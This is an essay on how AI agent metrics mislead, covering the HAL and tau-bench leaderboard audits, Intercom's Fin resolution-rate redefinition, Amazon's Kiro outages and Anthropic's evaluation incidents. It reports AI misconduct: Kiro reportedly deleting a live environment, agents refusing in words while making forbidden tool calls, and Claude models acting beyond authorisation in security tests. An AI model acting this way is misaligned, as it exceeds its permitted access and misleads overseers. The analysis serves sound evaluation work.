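Running the evaluation again with the same harness and grader wouldn't have helped, because the second run would have skipped many of the same kinds of episode. Before HAL added its warnings, every row on *TAU-bench Airline* had a tick to show that HAL's team had reproduced the result, but the tick didn't show that the result was valid.

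### What HAL confirmed and what remains uncorrected

Liu reported the three HAL errors on 3 September 2026. On 7 October, a maintainer replied that the team had reproduced all of them on its own archive and had added warnings to the leaderboard. The airline page now describes the Generalist's scores as a lower bound that readers shouldn't compare directly with Tool-Calling's. According to the cost note, the overstatement varies from row to row. Another notice tells people who download the records to remove the grader's actions from them, including those in the middle.

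HAL responded quickly and candidly, but as of 3 November it had not changed the scores or the archived records, or recalculated the costs. It had archived its code repository in July and had already stopped adding new models. People who downloaded the records before October, or copied a score into a paper, won't see the warnings unless they go back to the website.

By then, the tau-bench and tau2-bench maintainers had not replied to the reports Liu filed. A volunteer had written a fix for the telecom error, but the maintainers had not yet adopted it.

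### How far the audit goes

The audit covers two leaderboards and has one author, Liu, who recalculated the HAL figures with a second, independently written program and published the scripts. The HAL team's confirmation is stronger evidence, because the team had good reason to look for mistakes in the audit. The tau2-bench maintainers have not confirmed the findings about their leaderboard, although the banking regrade reproduces an official score exactly.

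Liu expects similar errors on other leaderboards because the conditions that caused them are common. For example, many benchmarks grade a conversation only when it ends, and every new harness has its own way of ending one. This is a good reason to check other leaderboards, but two carefully maintained cases can't show how many have the problem. None of the errors changes which generation of models ranks higher, so the leaderboards could still serve as a rough guide.

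An agent can still get the wrong score when every episode is graded, because grading doesn't fix the 24 faulty airline tasks that Rabanser and colleagues left out. A later HAL page, *Benchmark*, mentions problems such as wrong answer keys and contradictory policies.

*Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) found a different kind of fault on HAL. It examined whether agents on HAL's nine benchmarks could have had access to the answers. For four benchmarks, including the airline tasks, it confirmed that test material had leaked into places such as prompts, worked examples or the grader's inputs. HAL had itself withdrawn a third airline harness in December 2025 because its examples included tasks from the test. The researchers stress that their audit doesn't show that the leaks raised any scores. HAL's errors are also unusually visible because it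 publishes so much, while nobody outside a company could do the same audit on a private dashboard.

### Failed runs that nobody reports

Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026), in *Rollout Cards*, looked for missing failures in the software itself. (This is a different Liu.) They read the code of 50 popular repositories for training or evaluating agents and language models. None of them reports how many runs failed, crashed or were skipped next to the main score. The researchers sorted what they found into 51 entries, because one repository handles failures in two ways:

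| What the code does with failed runs | Entries |
|---|---|
| Lets them distort the main score without saying so | 11 |
| Drops them, or otherwise hides them, with no visible count | 31 |
| Logs them somewhere, but not next to the score | 9 |

The coding harness SWE-agent removes runs that crash or reach their cost limit from the file it submits for grading. Suppose an agent attempts 100 bugs, fixes 40 and reaches the cost limit on 20. Its success rate is 40%, but a grader that divides by the number of submissions will report 50%. FastChat, which produces some widely cited chatbot rankings, discards a conversation when it can't parse the LLM judge's verdict. If that happens more often with one model's answers than another's, the ranking can change, and readers can't tell this from the published score.

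Masters and colleagues chose the repositories to cover several kinds of software, so the result isn't an estimate for all agent research. The repositories do include many of the tools researchers use most, such as the official code for SWE-bench and tau-bench.

They also took saved outputs from several benchmarks and changed only the rule that turns them into a score.

| Saved outputs | Rules compared | Change in score |
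|---|---|---|
| Answers to GPQA, a set of science questions | Different ways of extracting the answer | 1.0 point |
| Answers to BrowseComp, a test of web research | Fixed rules or an LLM judge | 4.2 points |
| Tau-bench conversations | Final database or the agent's tool calls | 16.9 points |
| Entries to machine learning competitions in MLE-bench | Better than the median or good enough for a gold medal | 20.9 points |

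The tau-bench result matters most to someone choosing an agent, because the change of rule reversed the order of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Neither rule is obviously right, since checking the tool calls can fail an agent that reaches the correct result by a different route, and checking the database can pass an agent that does nothing. The MLE-bench difference is larger, with the share of entries that passed falling from 34.2% to 13.3%, but it is less surprising because few people would expect a gold medal to be as easy to win as a place in the top half. The difference is misleading only if a report calls both figures the "pass rate".

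Missing patches can also change the apparent gap between agents. On SWE-bench Verified, the harnesses SWE-agent and Agentless used the same version of GPT-4o. SWE-agent submitted no patch for 50 of the 500 bugs, and Agentless submitted none for four. Agentless leads by 15.6 points if a missing patch counts as a failure, but by 13.3 if the grader ignores it, which favors the agent that more often submits no patch.

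Masters and colleagues list 37 cases in which different software, or different settings of the same software, gives different results or uses one name for different measures. Only five of these compare two calculations on the same output or request. In one of the five, two ways of counting the tokens in a single request gave 260,421 and 130,213, almost the same doubling as in HAL's costs. Another 13 compare separate runs or reports for the same model and task, so something besides the scoring rule might also have differed.

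They propose publishing a "rollout card" with each score, containing the record of every run, the rule that produced the score, and a list of what that rule left out. They demonstrate the benefit with GAP, a safety benchmark for agents that use tools. Of 4,855 saved responses whose text the benchmark had labelled safe, 1,002 (20.6%) came with a forbidden tool call. In nearly all of those, the agent refused the request in words but carried out a forbidden action. An overseer who read only the replies would have counted these responses as safe.

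A rollout card can't correct a record that was already wrong when it was saved. A card made from HAL's original airline archive would have preserved the 58 idle agents along with the perfect action sequences wrongly recorded for them.

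## A customer-service vendor's resolution rate and its 2026 redefinition

Outsiders can't audit a private dashboard, but some vendors publish the rules behind theirs. One is Intercom, which sells Fin, an AI agent that answers customers' questions for other companies. In May 2026 the company renamed itself Fin and kept "Intercom" as the name of its help desk software, as Fisher (2026) reports in *Intercom Rebrands to Fin as AI Agent Becomes the Core Business*. In June, Salesforce agreed to buy the company for about $3.6 billion (Salesforce, 2026). Here, "Intercom" means the company and "Fin" means the agent.

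The best-known metric for Fin, Intercom's customer-service agent, is its resolution rate, the share of conversations it resolves. Intercom charges clients $0.99 for each resolution, so the same count affects how good the agent looks and how much the client pays. Intercom's chief technology officer wrote in *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026) that this pricing had tied revenue directly to Fin's performance. Intercom now also charges for some planned handoffs to staff, but those don't raise the resolution rate.

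### What counts as resolved

Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* defines a resolution by what the customer does after Fin's last answer. The customer either confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. Intercom calls the second case an assumed resolution. For companies that use Fin with another firm's help desk, Fin's pricing page gives the waiting time for an assumed resolution as 24 hours.

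| What happens | How Intercom treats it |
|---|---|
| The customer replies "Ok thanks" to an answer | Confirmed resolution |
| The customer gets an answer and writes nothing more | Assumed resolution |
| The answer frustrates the customer, who leaves without a word | Assumed resolution |
| A member of staff steps in after Fin's answer, but the customer hasn't asked for more help | Resolution |
| Fin asks a clarifying question and the customer doesn't reply | No resolution |
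| The customer returns to the same conversation for more help | Intercom cancels the resolution and the charge |

Parts of this rule are fairly strict. A greeting from Fin doesn't count as an answer, and if the customer comes back, the charge is cancelled, even in a later billing period. If Fin detects frustration and hands the customer to staff, the client pays nothing.

One exception that is harder to defend applies when a client sets Fin to collect information before a handoff. If a customer asks for a person and then leaves without supplying that information, Intercom can still count a resolution and charge for it, although Sher says elsewhere on the same page that clients don't pay when a customer explicitly asks for a person.

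### What silence can mean

A customer who stops writing may have solved the problem, but may also have given up, phoned instead, or believed a wrong answer, such as that the shop refuses returns on sale items when it accepts them. Someone who has to wait two days to see whether a repair worked will also be silent for the first 24 hours.

When a customer goes silent after Fin's answer, an assumed resolution is much like an ungraded episode that the analyst counts as a success. Suppose Fin answers 500 customers and counts 250 conversations as resolved, 50 confirmed and 200 assumed. The resolution rate is 50%, but if none of the silent customers got what they needed, the true rate is 10%. Both extremes are unlikely, but the resolution rate alone doesn't show where the true rate falls between them. Clients can calculate this range for their own conversations because Fin's *Reporting metrics &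 attributes*, a glossary for its reports, lists confirmed and assumed resolutions as separate counts. Even a customer who confirms a resolution may only be being polite and may not have tried the answer yet.

Intercom's guide for buyers, *Resolution Rate vs. Deflection Rate*, criticises Fin's rivals for reporting containment, the share of conversations that end without a handoff, because it can't distinguish between "a customer who left satisfied and one who gave up in frustration". Fin's rule is stricter, since Fin must have given an answer and the customer must not have objected to it. But it still can't distinguish satisfied customers from frustrated ones when they leave in silence.

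The guide advises buyers to ask what share of resolved conversations customers reopen within 24 hours. The glossary's closest measure is the recontact rate, which counts customers who start a *new* conversation within 24, 48 or 72 hours of a resolution. This count is divided by all conversations, not just resolved ones, which makes the rate look small. Suppose a company has 1,000 conversations, Fin resolves 250 of them, and 50 of those customers start a new conversation the next day. The recontact rate is about 5%, although a fifth of Fin's resolutions were followed by another contact. Some of those customers may have had a different question, and the measure misses anyone who phoned a number outside the system.

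A few clients have checked the count against their own reading of the conversations. *Fin's flawed resolution assumption* (bosbeest, 2025), a post on Intercom's forum, describes four weeks in which Fin took part in 40 conversations and Intercom marked 16 (40%) as resolved. bosbeest judged that Fin had not solved nine of those 16. That leaves seven of 40, or 17.5%, although the post gives the corrected rate as 12.5%. This is one client's judgement of its own conversations, and even if the 16 were a random sample, the share of wrongly marked resolutions could be anywhere from about 33% to 77%.

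The complaint was mainly about cases where staff step in and solve the problem themselves. At an event that month, Intercom had announced that a reply from staff would cancel the charge, but its employees then told the forum that the announcement was wrong and apologised. Someone who built a tool for recounting resolutions later replied to an earlier thread, bosbeest's *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design* (2025), explaining that only a message from the customer can stop the 24-hour clock. The reply suggests that clients export a month of conversations and count those in which staff replied after Fin's last answer.

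### A smaller denominator

In June and July 2026, Intercom left the definition of a resolution alone and changed which conversations it divides by. Sher explains the change in *Update to Fin performance metrics*, which defines three rates:

- involvement rate = conversations Fin was involved in / all conversations
- resolution rate = conversations Fin resolved / conversations Fin was involved in
- automation rate = conversations Fin resolved / all conversations

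The automation rate is therefore the product of the other two. "Involved" used to include every conversation in which Fin was active. It now excludes conversations that Intercom calls constrained, in which Fin had no opportunity to answer. A conversation can be constrained because the client has told Fin to pass the topic to staff, Fin has reached a usage limit, or the customer said "Hi" and never asked anything.

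Sher's example is a company called Examply with 1,000 conversations in a month. Fin was active in 750, had the opportunity to answer 500 and resolved 250.

| Metric | Old definition | New definition |
|---|---|---|
| Involvement rate | 750 / 1,000 = 75% | 500 / 1,000 = 50% |
| Resolution rate | 250 / 750 = 33% | 250 / 500 = 50% |
| Automation rate | 250 / 1,000 = 25% | 250 / 1,000 = 25% |

Examply's resolution rate rises by half although Fin does exactly what it did before. The new rate is the old rate divided by (1 − c), where c is the share of active conversations in which Fin was constrained. At Examply c is a third, but a client that lets Fin answer nearly everything will see almost no difference.

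The new rate better measures how Fin does when it gets a chance to answer. It made little sense to count a conversation against Fin when the customer only said "Hi". Clients can also now see in the reports why Fin couldn't answer, which Sher says was previously a "blind spot".

### Sending the hard conversations to staff

The new definition also makes the resolution rate depend more on how the client sets Fin up. Suppose 200 of Examply's 500 conversations are about billing disputes, and Fin resolves only 20 of those. Examply then tells Fin to pass every billing dispute to staff without answering.

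| | Fin tries billing disputes | Staff take billing disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations Fin can answer | 500 | 300 |
| Conversations Fin resolves | 250 | 230 |
| Resolution rate, new definition | 50% | 77% |
| Resolution rate, old definition | 33% | 31% |
| Automation rate | 25% | 23% |

Fin's resolution rate rises by 27 points, although it resolves 20 fewer conversations and performs exactly as before on the 300 it keeps. The resolution rate rises whenever a client takes away conversations that Fin resolves less often than its average. The automation rate falls if Fin would have resolved any of those conversations.

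Examply may still have made the right decision, since 180 customers no longer go through a failed conversation with Fin before they reach a person. But it would be a mistake to read 77% as a sign that Fin has improved and to supervise it less. A manager whose bonus depends on the resolution rate also has a reason not to let Fin try anything difficult.

The old definition gave a better warning in this example because it kept the 200 disputes in the denominator. But the old rate would also have risen, from 33% to 42% (230 out of 550), if Examply had sent the disputes straight to staff so that Fin was never active in them.

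Customers can also shrink the resolution rate's denominator. Intercom counts Fin as constrained when someone asks for a person before asking a question. If Fin's bad answers lead regular customers to ask for a person first, Intercom leaves their conversations out of the resolution rate, and the damage appears only in the other two rates.

In *Fin AI Agent Automation Rate*, Dawn P recommends the automation rate as the headline figure for executives, which is sensible because its denominator is harder to change. The rate still includes every assumed resolution. It also includes some work done with staff, since a conversation counts as Fin's if an employee approves Fin's draft or gives Fin the answer to send. The page says that the rate excludes Custom Answers, which are replies the client prepared in advance. This seems to conflict with the formula, because the glossary counts conversations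 that end with a Custom Answer as resolved by Fin. If 50 of Examply's 250 resolutions ended with a Custom Answer, the automation rate would be 25% by the formula and 20% by the description.

For some companies, the automation rate provides no separate warning because it equals the resolution rate. Intercom's *Fin AI Agent automation rate* explains that when a client on another help desk doesn't share its full support volume, the software counts Fin as involved in every eligible conversation.

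### What Intercom disclosed

Intercom's redefinition was more open than most of those described so far. Sher gave both formulas and said that the resolution rate would rise but resolutions and bills would stay the same. For about a month, clients could switch the standard dashboards between the old and new definitions. Existing custom reports kept the old definition, and the glossary still lists the old metrics with "legacy" after their names.

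A reader who missed the announcement could still misread the metric. Intercom applied the new definition to new clients from 25 June and moved existing clients to it between 1 and 8 July. Standard dashboards and the weekly summary email changed automatically, and the main metric is still called "resolution rate". A manager at Examply who reads only the email would have seen the rate rise from about 33% in June to 50% after the change.

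On 3 August Intercom removed the switch, along with the banners and notes that explained the change. Someone who joined the company in September would have seen nothing on the standard dashboard indicating that the definition was new. An older custom report would still show 33% while the dashboard showed 50%, so two managers could quote different figures from Intercom's software and both be correct.

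Comparisons over time are also difficult. Intercom did not regenerate the past entries in its Trends feature, and data under the new definition begin on 1 October 2025. To compare July 2026 with July 2025, a client has to use the legacy metric for both months. However, according to Sher, in *Monitor Fin's performance with clarity and confidence*, the new dashboard divides all conversations into those where Fin was involved, constrained or not active, so a client can see when the denominator has shrunk.

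### A different change at Zendesk

Zendesk, which sells a competing help desk, redefined its rate six weeks earlier by changing the numerator. It waits 72 hours for the customer to write again, then uses a language model to read the conversation and judge whether the agent dealt with the request satisfactorily. If so, the resolution is labeled "verified" and the client pays for it. Otherwise, it is labeled "contained" and is free.

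This rule is more cautious about silence than Intercom's, though the model can make the same kinds of mistake as the judges described earlier. But according to Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026), from 18 May the automated resolution rate includes contained resolutions as well as verified ones, so a conversation now counts whether or not it passes the check.

To see how much the definitions matter, suppose Zendesk's categories covered the same 750 conversations at Examply, and its model rejected 100 of the 250 resolutions. Ignoring the different waiting times, the rates would be:

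| Definition | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Zendesk, before 18 May 2026 | 150 / 750 | 20% |
| Zendesk, after 18 May 2026 | 250 / 750 | 33% |
| Intercom, before the change | 250 / 750 | 33% |
| Intercom, after the change | 250 / 500 | 50% |

A buyer who compared Zendesk's old rate with Intercom's new one would conclude that Fin was two and a half times as good, even though the conversations were identical. Zendesk warned clients that the rate might rise, and it shows verified and contained resolutions separately. It also applied the new categories to conversations up to two years old, which makes the trend in its rate easier to follow than the trend in Intercom's.

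### Billing records read as evaluation

A resolution count is a reasonable basis for an invoice if both sides have agreed on the rule, but buyers and investors also read it as a measure of how good the agent is. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* describes several kinds of mismatch that can arise when people use operational data this way. The scheme fits Fin closely, though the paper's only detailed case is automated driving and the paper says that others still need to test how well the scheme transfers.

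A resolution rate may not measure solved problems, as when a customer's silence is counted as a resolution. Its denominator may not match the claim being made, and the 2026 change shows how much this choice affects the rate. Conditions may differ between clients, since one client's customers ask about passwords and another's dispute bills. The way the data are produced can also distort them, for example when only the customer's messages can undo a resolution.

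The paper proposes that evaluators write an "evaluation contract" before they use such data. The contract would state the claim, the outcome and denominator that support it, the conditions it covers, and who controls the records. The paper also advises companies to decide what to record before deployment, because they may not be able to recover the information later. Intercom's new rate, which has no history before October 2025, may be an example of this problem.

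Published averages for Fin show why a contract would help. In March 2026 Intercom gave an average resolution rate of 67%, rising by about one point a month. In June Salesforce referred to examples of agents resolving an average of 76% of "support volume", which sounds like the automation rate. In its announcement of the completed purchase (2026), Salesforce gave 76% as the average *resolution* rate. At Examply the automation rate is 25%, half the resolution rate of 50%.

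The monthly trend would have brought the rate to only about 70% by June, so something else probably contributed to the rise to 76%. Fin may have improved faster, or the average may cover different clients, since Intercom mentioned 7,000 teams in March and the buyers' guide mentions 12,000 customers. The new denominator could also have raised the figure, but the 76% was public ten days before any client had the new definition, so the rollout itself can't explain the increase. The guide tells buyers to ask vendors what their denominator includes, but doesn't say whether the 76% it quotes includes constrained conversations.

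The paper also points out that the company with the best records often has an interest in the result. Intercom holds the records, writes the definition and earns money from each resolution. Its figures may still be right, and nobody else could calculate an average across thousands of clients. A client can at least read its own conversations and judge whether customers who stopped replying got what they needed, but a buyer can't check this from the published averages alone.

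## Outages at Amazon and the question of whose error it was

In mid-December 2025, Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had an outage in part of mainland China. A tool that customers use to track their spending stopped working after AWS engineers let an AI agent called Kiro make changes to the system. People dispute whether the outage was Kiro's failure, and Amazon had a stake in the dispute because it sells Kiro. Any company that keeps a failure rate for its agents has to decide whether to count a failure as the agent's when a person also made a mistake.

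### The December outage

The *Financial Times* broke the story in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the newspaper's report. After engineers allowed Kiro to make changes, it decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who used them, and the changes did not need the second person's approval that AWS normally requires. A senior employee said there had been at least two such outages, both "small but entirely foreseeable". The other involved a different tool, Amazon Q Developer.

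Amazon published a rebuttal the next day. It blamed a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) and said the same issue could arise with any developer tool or with manual work. It also said that only Cost Explorer, a cost-tracking tool, had failed, and that no customer had contacted Amazon about it. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes Amazon as saying the cause was "user error, not AI error". Amazon also said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", and that it was a "coincidence" that AI tools were involved.

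The rebuttal doesn't give the length of the outage, and TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that it neither confirms nor denies that Kiro deleted the environment. The rebuttal calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson told GeekWire that this event took place elsewhere in Amazon, so the disagreement is about where it happened.

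Amazon said in its rebuttal that the December outage was in one of 39 geographic regions, but told The Decoder that it was in one of two regions in mainland China. Both can be true, but the larger denominator makes the outage sound trivial.

### The March outages and the deleted phrase

On 5 March 2026, Amazon's shopping site failed for about six hours, and customers couldn't check out or see prices. It was one of four high-severity incidents in a week, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. A document prepared for the following Tuesday's operations meeting originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, but somebody deleted that reference before the meeting.

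Roytburg credits the *Financial Times*, which saw both versions, with reporting the deletion, while Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, credits CNBC. Neither article establishes who removed the phrase or why. An editor might cut a factor because it was wrong or because it was embarrassing.

Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. But Amazon describes the cause as "unrelated to AI", because its systems let an engineer's mistake do more damage than it should have.

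The document and Amazon's reply may both be accurate, because the document described a trend over several months, while Amazon counted incidents from a single week.

The newspaper also reported that senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues (recounted in Rogelberg, 2026, *'Proceed with caution'*). Amazon says it introduced no such requirement. According to CNBC's account of the internal documents, the senior vice president in charge, Dave Treadwell, wrote that safeguards for generative AI were not fully established and promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the store. This friction could mean extra checks without a formal approval rule.

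| | Amazon accepts | Rests on unnamed sources or leaked documents | Amazon denies |
|---|---|---|---|
| December | Cost Explorer failed in one Chinese region; AI tools were involved; an engineer had too much access; AWS now requires peer review for access to live systems | Kiro deleted the environment; the outage lasted 13 hours | AI was the cause; a second event affected AWS |
| March | Several outages hit the shopping site in a week; one involved bad advice from an AI tool | Generative AI was a factor in a longer trend; somebody deleted the reference to it; Treadwell promised "controlled friction" | AI-written code played a part; AWS was involved; engineers face new approval rules |

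### Three rules for counting an agent's failures

An *involvement rule* counts every failure in which the agent took part. A *cause rule* counts failures that would not have happened without the agent's action. A *comparison rule* is narrower and counts a failure only if the same harm would not have happened with another tool or with a person working by hand.

| Rule | December outage | March incident with the wiki |
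|---|---|---|
| Involvement | Counts | Counts |
| Cause | Counts, if Kiro did delete the environment | Probably counts, since the engineer followed the tool's advice |
| Comparison | Unknown | Unknown, since the engineer might have read the same outdated page |

If the newspaper's sources are right, the December outage of Cost Explorer would not have happened without both an engineer with too much access and an agent that chose to delete the environment. The phrase "user error, not AI error" presents the two as alternatives, but a company can record both under the cause rule.

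Amazon's defence is closest to the comparison rule, but Amazon says that the same issue *could* occur with any tool, while the rule depends on whether it *would* have. A person with the same permissions could do almost anything that a coding agent does, so a company that excuses every failure that could have happened another way will record a failure rate near zero, however badly its agents behave.

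Such a metric can also improve while the agents cause more damage. Suppose a company gives its agents wider permissions, and they complete more tasks but also cause more outages. If the company attributes each outage to access controls, recorded agent failures stay flat while the number of tasks grows, so the failure rate falls.

Applying the comparison rule properly requires two rates. Suppose that agents and engineers face the same fault many times with the same permissions. The agent deletes the environment in 20 of 1,000 attempts, and engineers working by hand delete it in five. The share of the agent's deletions that go beyond what engineers would have done is

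(agent's rate − engineers' rate) / agent's rate = (20 − 5) / 20 = 75%

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate what share of smokers' lung cancers is due to smoking. It works for totals, but it can't show whether a particular outage would have happened anyway. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. That is the right comparison, but Amazon's statements contain no figures for it.

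### The best case for Amazon's rule

As more engineers use AI, more failures will count as AI failures under the involvement rule, even if AI is no more dangerous than what it replaced. Amazon's leadership set a goal of 80% weekly use of Kiro, according to Engadget. Suppose a company makes 10,000 changes a month and 1% of them cause an outage, whether or not AI is involved. If AI helps with 20% of the changes, 20 outages count as AI outages under the involvement rule. If it helps with 80%, 80 do, although the company still has 100 outages. The comparison rule would correctly show no problem specific to the agent.

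Amazon's explanation is also useful for deciding what to fix. Tighter permissions and a second reviewer protect a system from careless people and faulty scripts as well as from agents. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at a healthcare technology company, told TechTarget that engineers generally shouldn't be able to run commands on live systems, with or without AI.

But a failure metric sometimes needs to track something other than the best thing to repair. Permissions will sometimes be wrong again, and classifying an outage as "user error" doesn't help a manager decide how closely to supervise Kiro, because that depends on what Kiro tends to do with whatever access it has.

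In *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, Quinn (2026) notes that AWS normally takes responsibility for its outages and doesn't publish posts disputing press coverage of routine ones. Once AI came into question, Amazon published two such posts in three weeks. Quinn, who advises companies on their AWS bills and writes to entertain, may be overstating the importance of the tone. A stronger point is that Amazon credits AI when work goes well and blames people when it doesn't. Roytburg reports that Amazon's chief executive had written that "efficiency gains" from AI would let the company employ fewer people. A company that credits AI with every task it helped with, but blames it only for harm that no other tool could have done, will overstate AI's benefits relative to its harm.

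### The best case for the OECD's rule

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, uses a much broader definition. Its paper *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The harm can be an injury, a disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. "Use" includes unintentional misuse, so an event can still count as an AI incident if an engineer made a mistake with permissions.

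The purpose of collecting incidents is to learn from failures and prevent repeats, which doesn't require deciding who was most at fault. Outsiders can rarely establish exactly what an agent did, let alone what another tool would have done in its place. A narrower rule for which incidents to include would leave that judgement to the company, which has the records but also the most to lose. An analyst can later remove doubtful cases from a broad collection but can't add cases that nobody recorded.

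The OECD's monitor of AI incidents is less convincing than the definition it applies. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service supplies groups of articles, one language model screens them, and a larger one classifies those that remain. A third model writes a summary from three of the articles. The monitor is therefore an LLM judge whose input is press coverage instead of a transcript, and the OECD doesn't verify the facts.

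The OECD's entry on the December outage, *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool*, describes Kiro's changes as "unauthorized", but the newspaper reported that the engineers had allowed them. The entry classifies the event as a disruption of critical infrastructure because many businesses depend on cloud computing. Yet the service that failed only displays costs, and Amazon says computing and storage were unaffected. Unless customers lost money, the event seems to fit better in the OECD's category of "AI hazard", which covers events that could plausibly have led to such harm. The OECD's March entry, *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon*, lists AWS among the affected services, but Amazon denies that AWS was affected.

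Corrections may not reach these entries, because the monitor writes its summary when it adds an event and collects further articles for only four days. Its totals also need to be read with care, because the methodology page gives the daily yield as around 10 incidents and hazards in one place and 30 in another. The OECD changed its classification method in November 2024 and was relabelling older entries with the new method, which should make the series comparable once the relabelling is finished.

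The AI Incident Database, a separate public collection, handles the dispute more carefully. Its description in *Incident 1442* (2026) uses "reportedly" throughout and includes Amazon's denial. But a machine-generated classification on the same page lists the main cause as "AI". The entry also lists Cost Explorer, the service that went down, as one of the AI systems implicated. Someone who downloaded only the classifications would get a more confident account than the one the editors wrote.

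### How Anthropic changed its attribution

Anthropic faced a similar question after its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), Anthropic judged the events "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Much like Amazon, it put most of the blame on a human mistake that gave the tool too much access.

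By September, Anthropic had come to blame the models' behaviour as well, though it still believed that the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended. It pointed in particular to biased reasoning, where a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and recklessness, where a model risks harm to finish its task. The July account had relied on the models' written reasoning, which repeatedly described the targets as simulated. Anthropic concluded that this reasoning alone did not justify such strong claims about what the models believed.

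Researchers tested the explanation by restarting the models from various points in the recorded runs and changing the evidence they saw. Making it clearer that the environment was real had little effect on Claude Mythos 5, the model whose conduct most concerned Anthropic. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was real but assumed the target was part of the exercise. This model went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

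Anthropic also recreated a faulty test and tried other models on it, which is close to what the comparison rule requires. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. By the formula above, about 63% of Mythos 5's harmful runs were in excess of what the newer models would have produced under the same configuration mistake. This is only a rough guide because the recreated test really was a simulation, and the newer models said so before they acted. But every model had the same configuration, so it can't explain the difference between them.

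Amazon could do something similar by rebuilding the December environment and giving the same task and permissions to Kiro, other agents and engineers. It has less reason to, since a cost-tracking tool going down is far less serious than breaking into other organisations' systems. Like Amazon, Anthropic was investigating its own product, but it agreed to let METR, the evaluation organisation, investigate independently.

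Anthropic's count also changed. The July review covered about 141,000 runs and found three incidents, but it missed some runs that had internet access, and a fourth incident turned up among them. The four incidents involved seven runs, because one incident comprised four attempts at the same test, so a failure rate could count either incidents or runs.

### Would the law count it?

The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of several harms, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes:

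- death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The required link between the AI and the harm is as loose as the OECD's, so Amazon couldn't rely on the engineer's mistake alone. But the December outage doesn't appear to have caused any of the listed harms. Even if Cost Explorer were critical infrastructure, the disruption would have to be both serious and irreversible, and the service came back.

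The duty to report such incidents under Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, as Freshfields explains. These include AI used in hiring and in the safety components of critical infrastructure, but a general coding tool is unlikely to qualify. The duty also had not begun at the time of the outage. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, for some systems until December 2027.

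Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty under the EU AI Act to report serious incidents. If Kiro ran on such a model, the model's developer would have to report the outage only if it met the Act's definition of a serious incident. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists data on near misses among the things a report may contain, but regulators would receive that data only after an incident serious enough to report.

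California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of frontier models (the most computationally expensive ones) to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. The term covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident;
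- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The December outage is far below all of these thresholds. Anthropic's incidents were much more serious, but they would probably not meet the thresholds either, because Anthropic reported no injuries and found no attempt to conceal evidence.

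The harm from the Amazon outage was too small for either law to cover, so a regulator would never need to decide whether it was Kiro's error. High thresholds spare companies paperwork, but small outages can show how an agent uses its access before it breaks something more important. Under these laws, the only detailed record of such outages may be the company's own.

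## Checks that would have caught these errors

Overseers could have found most of the errors in the earlier cases with a few hours' or days' work. The table lists the check that takes the least work for each number.

| Number | What overseers took it to mean | What it counted | Divergence | Direction of the error | Cheapest check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time to failure | How long a user can expect a program to run | Average time across all users | Mis-specified | Either way, depending on the user | Split the figure by type of user |
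| New bugs per week | How close a program is to release | Reports that staff chose to file | Inverted | Too favourable | Ask someone with no stake in the count to test a neglected feature |
| Submit rate | Share of bugs the agent fixed | Runs that ended in a patch | Mis-specified | Too favourable | Test or read a random sample of patches |
| SWE-bench resolve rate | Share of bugs with a usable fix | Patches that passed hidden tests | Mis-specified | Either way | Ask maintainers to read some passes and some fails |
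| LLM judge's failure rate | Share of requests the agent mishandled | Conversations that a model marked as failed | Mis-specified | Too favourable | Have a person read ten passed conversations |
| Tau-bench score | Share of requests the agent handled correctly | Final databases that matched the answer key | Inverted | Too favourable to idle agents | Run a null agent |
| Outcome consistency | Dependability | Repeated results, good or bad | Inverted | Too favourable to weak agents | Run an always-failing agent |
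| Hacking terms in written reasoning | How often a model cheats | How often it writes about cheating | Inverted | Too favourable | Inspect a sample of its solutions |
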